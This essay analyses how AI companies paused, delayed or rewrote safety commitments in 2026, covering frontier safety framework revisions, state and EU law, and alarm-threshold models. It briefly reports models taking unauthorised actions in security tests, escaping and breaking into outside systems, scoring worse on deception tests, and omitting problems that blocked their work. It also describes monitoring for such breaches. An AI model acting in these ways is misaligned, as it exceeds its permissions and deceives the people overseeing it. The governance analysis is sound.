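On September 28, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent than earlier ones but also more likely to exceed its instructions. It had also scored worse than its predecessors on tests of deception (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while Jackson called it a cancellation. OpenAI dropped that version but planned to build later ones on the same base model, so both descriptions are fair.

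OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In its announcement, it reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, the new model more often failed to mention problems that had blocked its work. If GPT-6.1 was clearly worse than GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 is about as good, OpenAI fixed much of what had made it withhold GPT-6.1 but didn't exceed the standard it had accepted in September.

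### Anthropic's pause and its retreat in June

In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented this as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public than OpenAI. In February, however, Anthropic had revised its framework to drop an earlier commitment to pause training.

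On September 1 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its work because its models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests earlier in the year, incidents it had reported in July. It had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, and had stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, but some high-risk parts were waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. During the pause, the company had strengthened the enclosures in which it tests models and added real-time monitoring. By its own account, then, it had resumed training only where it had fixed the danger.

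The two statements are strictly compatible, because in August Anthropic was denying that its models had become too capable to develop safely, while the pause was a response to faulty test environments. But the pause lasted several weeks and apparently began around late July, when Anthropic reported the incidents, so it was probably still under way or had just ended when the company made its August statement. Readers were unlikely to guess this from the statement. Anthropic missed a chance to show that it would stop when something went wrong, and people who now hear the company say that no pause is necessary may wonder whether one is already under way.

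In its other reversal of 2026, Anthropic backed away from a safeguard, the hidden limits it had placed on AI research in Fable 5. It did so in June after protests, the same month that the government took the model offline. Neither company came closer that year to openly lifting a restriction under pressure. The protests were evidence that the limits annoyed people, but they did not indicate that the risk behind them was small.

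The secrecy makes the retreat harder to interpret. Users may object to a restriction because it gets in their way or because nobody told them about it, and a company that gives in to the second complaint hasn't necessarily become less willing to restrict its models. But a company gets no credit for a hidden safeguard while it works, and users who discover the safeguard also learn that the company hid it. As a result, people may be more suspicious of a later limit that Anthropic announces openly, because they wonder what else it has restricted.

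### Credit and suspicion

Toner, who had helped dismiss Altman in 2023, welcomed OpenAI's pause in August 2026. She argued that pacing AI development means companies taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they are forced to. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Freedman's second point slightly weakens his first, because a company that pauses to keep its staff might not pause when they are less worried.

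Other supporters credited employees for the pauses. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes a popular commentator who wondered whether the pauses were a success for the letter. Both companies link their training pauses to the incidents they disclosed in July, so the incidents are a likelier cause than the letter. The letter may have done more to make the companies talk about the pauses.

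The suspicion that the pauses were for show had some basis. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and Nolan observed that they seemed to be competing over which was more attuned to safety concerns. Calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it is powerful, a complaint critics had made about GPT-2. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, Jackson expected people to call the cancellation a bid for attention from investors and the public.

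He didn't accept that explanation himself, and the risk to OpenAI's business supports his view. OpenAI made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference, where it would have wanted to show a new model. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, so a company that only wanted to please them would have kept quiet. The timing may have helped OpenAI with President Trump, whom AI executives were due to meet the next day, but he had just said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was unlikely to reward a company for doing so.

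Another objection was that only OpenAI had a say. Jackson thought the company had made the right decision about GPT-6.1 but called relying on it to keep doing so "idiotic", because a rival could take advantage of any delay. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, called the decision great news but wanted independent oversight of how companies reach such decisions, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. In the same collection, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield complained that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see".

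Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". People can learn very little about the next pause from an ad hoc one, even if it is sincere.

### Did each pause make the next more believable?

Nobody seems to have surveyed what customers, officials or rival companies believed before and after each pause. The best evidence is what OpenAI did and how informed observers reacted, and it supports different conclusions about different beliefs.

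People probably became more confident that OpenAI will stop. Suppose an observer in July thought it equally likely that the company was committed to safety or mainly concerned with its image. After a serious break-in, a committed company would pause training for two weeks, say, 90% of the time, and an image-conscious one 60% of the time, because a short pause requires little sacrifice and looks good. The pause raises the chance that the company is committed from 50% to only 60%. If a committed company would cancel a finished model the day before a conference half the time, and an image-conscious one only a tenth of the time, the cancellation raises that chance from 60% to 88%.

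The numbers are invented, but they show why Jackson could say that the GPT-6.1 decision added weight to OpenAI's earlier pauses. Once people think the company is probably committed, they also reinterpret what it did in August. The restarts make no difference in this calculation, because a company would eventually resume training whether or not it was committed, and OpenAI had always said that it would. A restart would have damaged belief in OpenAI's resolve only if it had come before the company met its own conditions. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had met them, because OpenAI judged that itself.

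People also continued to believe the danger was real. The break-ins had victims, outside testers confirmed some of the worrying behaviour, and further testing supported the August warning about Astra. GPT-2 is the only one of these cases in which the danger may have been much smaller than the laboratory feared, and OpenAI had qualified that warning from the start.

OpenAI's assurances that it was safe to resume lost credibility. The company restarted its largest run on August 28 with stronger security, but another model escaped about three weeks later, and it halted training again the following week. It described Astra at release as its best-behaved model so far, but within four weeks a government laboratory reported a higher rate of unauthorised attacks. It resumed training on October 1, and outsiders then found more flaws. These failures show that OpenAI's confidence in a repair was not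 a reliable sign that the repair was complete, though they do not show that the company was insincere. People who have noticed this should want more evidence the next time it says it is ready to resume.

OpenAI shows no sign of the hesitation to act that criticism may have caused at the WHO. It halted training again less than a month after restarting its largest run, and days later it gave up a release. Critics of its earlier pauses had mostly said that they were too short or too private, which would push a company towards stopping sooner. That pressure could change direction. Freedman thought that the length and rigour of future pauses would depend on the market and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from inside a company. All of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were short, and in August and September its main rival was also holding back some of its own work. Pausing for six months while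 Anthropic or a Chinese laboratory pulled ahead would be much harder.

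## Safety triggers that AI laboratories rewrote

A company can cancel a safety intervention before it begins by changing the rule that would trigger it. The leading AI companies publish such rules in frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous abilities in a model to the safeguards it must have. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that 11 other companies had adopted something similar by early 2026.

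Under a typical framework, a company tests each new model for a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and compares the results with a threshold it set in advance. A model that reaches the threshold must have safeguards, such as better protection against theft or classifiers that block questions about weapons. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company is supposed to wait.

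Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with the evaluation group METR in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, calls these promises "if-then commitments". *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, gives their general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay development or release if it needs time to prepare them. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. The commitments also state in advance what evidence would change the plan, which is what Alexander asked about swine flu. But Karnofsky thought early commitments could let a company stop complying if a rival without such commitments was close to building more capable models.

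### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic wrote in its original *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the May 2025 version, the company still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that wording in February 2026.

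| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell behind | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training, except in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not train or deploy, but possibly relax its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones | Full tests every six months instead of three |
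| 2.2, May 2025 | The same | Stricter security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only if it had a clear lead, or if all its leading rivals had strong safeguards | Regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a note that it might consider pausing in other cases | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same | Threshold for automated AI research revised again |

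The February version also requires Anthropic to match a rival's better safeguards when they cost no more, but Anthropic wouldn't necessarily delay a model to do so. In the July version, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover, a promise that is nearly impossible to break because it only commits the company to considering a pause.

Some changes made the rules stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

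Anthropic did apply the policy when it first became demanding. In May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The company had not shown that the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, but could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. It said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

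Nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other work, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, as Karnofsky explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). By then the company had promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its rivals did. It had made a provisional safeguard lasting without ever confirming the danger, which counts against the idea that companies drop precautions as soon as the evidence looks weak. However, Anthropic said that ASL-3 had been feasible at a reasonable cost, and the unconditional promises that remained in February were mostly ones it was already keeping or expected to keep easily.

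Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. It gave a reasonable explanation, that people seeking weapons advice were more likely to trick a model than to steal one. But given the timing, an outsider could equally suspect that the company had lowered the standard because it was about to fail it.

The second change concerned AI that can do AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but it admits in its list of policy updates that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of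 the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

The change removed little practical protection, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its new risk reports cover similar ground. But the company replaced the trigger just as it was becoming unable to say that the trigger hadn't been met. In July it revised the replacement as well. The threshold now isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. This makes sense because Anthropic wants to detect runaway self-improvement, but it is hard to hold a company to a threshold that it has redefined twice in five months.

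### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic mainly argues in version 3.0 of the policy that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the most demanding safeguards among the industry recommendations. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, published by Semafor, reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

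The company had also found that it could not clearly tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. It had hoped that evidence of a crossing would persuade governments and rivals to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could not call the risk low, and those results were not enough to prove the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies could be finished.

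Karnofsky expected Anthropic to spend a long time unable to show either that the risk was low or that it was high. He thought a company that paused alone during that period would "mostly be seen as crying wolf". If he was right, keeping the old rule could have damaged the credibility of later warnings more than dropping it did. But he had pushed for the change for about a year, and OpenAI's experience that summer gives some reason to doubt his forecast. OpenAI slowed work on Astra when it merely could not rule out the danger, and informed observers mostly approved. However, that pause was partial and lasted weeks, whereas Karnofsky was thinking of one that might last years.

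Karnofsky expected it to last that long because the old policy's higher levels seemed to require security that could protect models from theft by hackers working for states. The research organisation RAND calls its highest standard for such security "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without a pause or something close to one.

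A trigger with such heavy consequences also gives the company a reason to avoid concluding that it has been met. Karnofsky describes "distortive pressures" on Anthropic's risk assessments, because staff knew what would follow if they declared that a model had crossed a line. Officials who expect blame for a false alarm want more evidence before they act. Here, the expected loss would have come from following the rule. If Karnofsky is right, the old rule was less firm than it appeared, since the company might have kept finding its models just below the threshold.

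Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* points to government pressure as another possible motive, but the timing was probably a coincidence. On the day Anthropic announced version 3.0, news broke that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, was pressing the company to give the military unrestricted use of its models. But Karnofsky had been working on the change long before, and the dispute was about what the military could do with the models, which the pause commitment did not govern.

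### The critics' case

Critics mostly accepted that the world had turned out differently from what Anthropic had hoped, but they objected that the company had let people rely on a promise it felt free to withdraw. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one reader recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic "to a mast", like Ulysses. The reader argued that nobody has committed to pausing under a condition if they can change the commitment at any time. Others said that people had chosen careers because of the policy.

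Karnofsky conceded that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. He also pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the policy contained an escape clause. Both points are true, but the escape clause helps his case less because Anthropic didn't invoke it when it removed the pause in February 2026. It rewrote the policy instead. The 2024 clause allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic promised to make the case for regulation to the US government when it did so.

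Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, kept it until it became inconvenient and then used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and they preferred the last option. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, so for them the promise had little credibility left to lose. They still worried that an admission of unacceptable risk in a report would attract much less attention than a halt, and that Anthropic would mostly be assessing its own work.

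Critics also expected the damage to spread. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now considered every laboratory's safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further. By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat. But one of its main examples was companies starting to accept military work, which doesn't show that anyone copied Anthropic's change to its pause rule.

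The strongest public reaction came nine months after the change. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding" to court investors, staff and the public, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The nonprofit's announcement cited the dropped commitment to pause, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, and also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

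More than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week, including Nobel laureates, AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. This range of signatories makes it poor evidence about the pause. Anthropic's reduced willingness to stop is unlikely to be why the last group signed, and the pledges take up only part of one sentence. "Quietly" is also an unfair description of version 3.0, which Anthropic announced in a public post and Karnofsky defended at great length the same day, though it fits the footnote about insiders better.

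Investors were untroubled. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the largest sum ever in a public offering. Investors have little reason to want the company bound by a rule that could halt its products.

The statement's introduction says it singles out Anthropic because the company, unlike its rivals, portrays itself as an AI safety company. A firm that had never promised to pause would have had no such promise to withdraw, so other companies may learn to promise less. Karnofsky said he would have wanted a far less ambitious first policy if he had known that people would treat later revisions as dishonourable.

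### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed a model's release only if its remaining risk after safeguards was rated "medium" or lower. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* relies more on judgement. Under it, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

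Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause easier to police than a general freedom to revise, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it relied on the strength of its safeguards, not on a rival's behaviour.

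OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated to 2023, according to Axios. By then it had already slowed work on Astra. The company did not raise the Critical threshold to exclude Astra, which became the first model it rated Critical.

The changes OpenAI described in August were stricter than the old rules. The framework had concentrated on what a model could do once released, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools. It now required this for its strongest models, with automated systems checking for unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive.

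This small rule avoids some of the problems of Anthropic's large one. It is triggered by an observed event instead of a disputed estimate of ability, and doubt leads to a pause. Pausing one training run also does little commercial damage, so staff have less reason to explain the alert away. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring itself adds about 20% to the computing it covers.

OpenAI released Astra two days after calling it Critical, the top threshold in its framework. Under the framework, OpenAI had committed to sufficient safeguards at that threshold and would itself judge what was sufficient. It had never quite committed to stopping, so the release may have surprised anyone who thought it had. The company could therefore keep the threshold unchanged and still decide, when a model reached it, how restrictive the threshold would be.

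### Which does more damage?

Rewriting a pause rule before it triggers a pause probably damages the credibility of a company's promises more than ending a pause that has served its purpose. Pausing shows that the company will accept some loss, and the rule still applies to the next model after work resumes. If the company deletes the rule beforehand, outsiders don't learn how it behaves under pressure, and they lose the standard they could have judged it by.

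The doubt also extends to promises that the company hasn't changed. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance each year that a company will drop a given commitment. The commitment then has a 73% chance of lasting three years (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If seeing one such change persuades the outsider that the yearly chance is really 30%, the chance of lasting three years falls to 34% for this and the company's other voluntary commitments. A justified restart gives outsiders no reason to change their estimate of the yearly chance.

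There are two important exceptions. Ending a pause under pressure, before the company has met its own conditions, does at least as much harm as changing the rule early, because the danger is then present and the company has shown that it will go ahead anyway. The other exception is a rule so demanding that nobody expects the company to obey it. Dropping such a rule early and openly does little harm because, like a flood-plain policy nobody believes, it has little credibility to lose. Williams and Freund saw Anthropic's pause commitment roughly this way, though the employees who talked about the mast evidently did not.

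The rewrite did less harm to belief in the danger, because Anthropic said that it could not deal with the risks alone, not that they were smaller than it had thought. That summer, after its models broke into other systems, the company paused some of its riskier training even though its policy no longer clearly required it to. That is a reason to judge AI companies more by what they do than by their frameworks, but outsiders can't see conduct in advance, and the framework was supposed to tell them what to expect.

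### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it.

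New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and follows much the same model. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and also requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

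These laws penalise a company for breaking its own rule but let it change the rule if it explains why. A company that expects to miss a threshold's requirements therefore has a legal reason to rewrite the threshold first. A $1 million fine is a weak deterrent for a company that has just raised $81 billion, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might hurt it more.

The pause commitment may never have been legally enforceable. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Anyone who wants to know which of Anthropic's promises a court might enforce has to read both documents.

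The European Union goes somewhat further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and most of the leading companies have signed a code of practice on how to do this. Signatories must record how and why they changed their frameworks and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days. They also commit not to proceed with a model if they judge its risks unacceptable, which is the closest any of these regimes comes to the pause that Anthropic gave up. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But each company still defines acceptable risk for itself, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny.

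## Where to set the threshold when a false alarm costs credibility

Whoever writes a safety trigger, for an AI model or a river in flood, has to decide how likely the danger must be before somebody acts. The standard rule, which the shopkeeper in the inspector example followed, uses the probability of harm, *p*, the cost of intervening, *C*, and the loss that the intervention would prevent, *L*:

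intervene when *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a short closure costs 1, in millions of pounds, and would prevent an accident costing 20. The threshold is then 1/20, or 0.05.

### Adding credibility to the calculation

The standard rule treats each decision as if no other would follow. But a false alarm may leave people less willing to respond next time, and so may a miss. Let *K* be the later harm that results from a false alarm and *M* the later harm that results from a miss, in the same units as *C* and *L*. The expected costs are then:

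intervening: *C* + (1 − *p*)*K*

waiting: *p*(*L* + *M*)

The threshold is the probability at which these are equal:

*p*\* = (*C* + *K*) / (*L* + *K* + *M*)

With *C* at 1 and *L* at 20, it moves like this:

| Credibility lost in a false alarm (*K*) | Credibility lost in a miss (*M*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 4/23 ≈ 0.17 |
| 3 | 10 | 4/33 ≈ 0.12 |
| 1 | 10 | 2/31 ≈ 0.06 |

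A *K* of 3 is about right if one false alarm makes people 15 percentage points less likely to act on a later danger of the same size, since 15% of 20 is 3. *K* may be close to zero for tornado warnings, where the surveys disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to respond.

The official who feared blame made much the same calculation and also arrived at a higher threshold. Here the higher threshold can be the right one, because *K* is a loss to the public, while blame hurts only the official. Adding *M* lowers the threshold again, though slowly. With *K* at 3, *M* would have to be 57 to bring the threshold back to 0.05, because at that level of risk intervening is 19 times as likely to produce a false alarm as not intervening is to produce a miss.

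The formula holds only if people recognise a successful intervention. If they mistake every success for a false alarm, the intervener loses *K* whether or not the danger was real, and the threshold in the third row rises from 0.12 to 4/30, or 0.13.

An intervener can respond to a high *K* by raising the threshold, which protects credibility but causes more misses, or by lowering *K*, which makes early intervention worthwhile. Suppose ten warning signs arrive over several years, each with a 10% chance of being real, so that on average one is. With *K* at 3 and *M* at 10, acting on all ten creates a loss of 10 from the interventions and 27 from nine false alarms, or 37 in total. Ignoring all ten creates a loss of 30, so the intervener should ignore them and accept the accident. If *K* falls to 1, the loss from acting on all ten drops to 19, and the accident doesn't happen. The intervener has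 at least some control over *K*, because people who understand why a single false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning, according to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023).

### When false alarms reduce compliance

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, modelled the loss of credibility as a change in the public's behaviour instead of adding a fixed penalty. They begin by assigning dollar values to the fable. Six villagers lose $60 of work if they spend an hour running up the hill, and a wolf would take about three sheep, worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of one is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his cries might be false. The villagers stopped responding when about 67% of his cries had been false. Roulston and Smith suggest that he may have overestimated how rational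 the villagers were.

In their model, a forecaster warns whenever the probability of bad weather passes a threshold, and only some people obey. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms, so more people obey. The simplest version assumes that forecasts are reliable, that every probability from 0 to 1 comes up equally often, and that compliance equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns at 10% gets 10% compliance. If precautions cost almost nothing, warnings with a threshold of *t* prevent this share of the total loss:

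*t*(1 − *t*²)

At a threshold of 10%, the warnings prevent only a tenth of the loss because hardly anyone listens. At 90%, nearly everyone listens, but so many dangers arrive without a warning that only 17% of the loss is prevented. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, which prevents 38%. The standard rule would have put it near zero. Britain's Met Office was using a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it.

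In one case with a milder form of intolerance, precautions cost a hundredth of the loss, so the standard threshold is 0.01. About 40% of people obey at that threshold. Raising it to 0.30 increases compliance to about 79% and cuts the total cost by more than half.

The gain from raising the threshold shrinks to less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms. People then wait for near-certain warnings, which hardly ever come. An agency that guards against rare catastrophes may well be in this position.

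Roulston and Smith assumed their compliance curves rather than measuring them. In their model, compliance can only rise with the threshold, so misses never damage trust. The salt experiment contradicts this, because students complied least with the aid that gave the fewest false alarms and missed the most freezing nights. Compliance in the model also doesn't depend on past outcomes, so a run of bad luck this year doesn't affect next year's response.

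Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, added both features to a simulation of 1,000 years of floods. In the simulation, trust rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a miss. Even when precautions were free, forecasters did best with a fairly high threshold, because each false alarm had an "implicit cost" in later floods, the same quantity as *K*. The best threshold was higher when trust was eight times as sensitive to false alarms as to misses than when those sensitivities were reversed.

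The choice of threshold mattered most where floods were rare, since forecasters there had few chances to regain trust. Shutdowns are rarer still, which is a reason to take *K* seriously for them. But Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data don't fully support their account of trust, and their simulation isn't evidence that the cry-wolf effect exists, because they built the effect into it.

Roulston and Smith themselves advise publishing probabilities and letting each user decide. Earlier research partly supports this. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, note that numerical risks can improve people's decisions but don't achieve the full possible benefit. The advice also suits weather forecasts better than shutdowns, because someone still has to decide whether to close the factory.

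### A warner who manages its reputation

Neither of these models lets the forecaster misrepresent what it knows. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) models a public agency that can. The agency, inspired by the WHO, privately receives early information about a series of threats and tries to persuade someone else, such as a government, to take precautions. Its reputation is the government's belief that its information is accurate, which the government revises by comparing past warnings with what happened. *Warning against a pandemic*, by de Véricourt, explains that a government may not want to act even if it believes the warning, because it is protecting its own economy while the WHO is trying to protect the world.

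The agency has to trade today's response against its reputation for later threats, and its best policy turns out to depend on how good that reputation already is:

| The agency's reputation | What it does | As its reputation improves within this range |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Downplays threats | It downplays more |
| Moderate | Passes on everything it knows | No change |
| High | Sometimes exaggerates threats | It exaggerates less |

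Downplaying amounts to warning at a higher threshold and exaggerating to warning at a lower one, so in this model no single threshold is right for every agency. The model also implies that if a highly trusted agency loses a little of its reputation after a false alarm but stays in the high range, it should exaggerate more than before, not become more timid.

Alizamir and colleagues checked their results under several changes to the assumptions, including less accurate early information and disasters that strike without notice. These checks strengthen the mathematical result but don't show that real agencies behave this way, and de Véricourt writes that only robust econometric studies could confirm it. The WHO's quick declaration over H1N1 and its slow one over Ebola would fit an agency whose reputation had fallen from high to low, but nobody had measured that reputation, and the Ebola delay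 had many other possible causes. The model also applies poorly to an intervener that can compel people, such as the Commerce Department, which didn't need Anthropic to believe its warning about Fable.

### Triggers that fire when nobody can rule out the danger

AI companies have sometimes acted because they could not show that a model was safe. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on that basis, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra when it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability. Suppose a company has to act unless it can show that the chance of danger is below 5%. It then has to act on every model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, though nine in ten of them are harmless. The company has accepted these false alarms in advance in return for fewer misses.

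Outsiders may take false alarms as evidence that the stated probabilities were wrong. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a story on an online forum, villagers run out, find no wolf and conclude that the boy's probabilities are wrong. But if each of his warnings has a 5% chance of being right, there is a 36% chance that no wolf will appear in 20 warnings.

The number of false alarms also depends on the tests. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. The tests never clear a dangerous model, but they clear only 60% of the harmless ones and are inconclusive for the rest. If the company restricts every model that isn't cleared, it restricts 46, and 36 of those restrictions (78%) are false alarms. With better tests that clear 90% of the harmless models, false alarms drop to 9 and no more dangerous models get through. Raising the threshold would also reduce false alarms,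 but it would let more dangerous models through.

So far the record of such triggers in AI is too short to reveal a false alarm ratio.

### Testing again and again

Even an accurate test produces false alarms if people run it often enough. Suppose a test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, and a company checks each model for four dangers at five stages of training. If the 20 results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

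1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Repeated tests add less to the risk of a false alarm when each one mostly reuses the data from the one before, because the results tend to agree, but they still add some. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes how McPherson, a British statistician, explained the problem to doctors. Researchers normally accept a 5% risk of declaring that a useless treatment works. If they check the accumulating results ten times and stop at the first positive one, the risk rises to nearly 20%. McPherson proposed requiring stronger evidence at each check. With ten checks, a limit of 1.07% at each one keeps the overall risk at 5%.

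Later statisticians distributed the risk in different ways. These limits, from Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, are for a trial with five equally spaced checks. They apply to the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a result at least as strong if the treatment did nothing:

| Method | Limit at the first four checks | Limit at the final check |
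|---|---|---|
| Pocock | About 0.016 | About 0.016 |
| Peto | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | Very strict at first, then looser | About 0.04 |

A newer method, alpha spending, lets researchers use up the 5% gradually over the course of the trial, so they don't have to fix the exact time of each check. A Brazilian trial of clot removal in stroke patients used this method. The researchers planned to enrol 690 patients and set a limit of 0.0125 for the first check. When 174 patients had completed their follow-up, the p-value was 0.004, and the trial stopped early because the procedure worked.

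Regulators face the same problem with vaccines already in use, because their analysts may test for side effects every week. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review by Pfizer researchers, give the example of the shingles vaccine Shingrix. Early monitoring signalled a fivefold increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome that didn't last as more data came in. They say such false signals can arise from repeated testing, and also because the first people vaccinated tend to be at higher risk.

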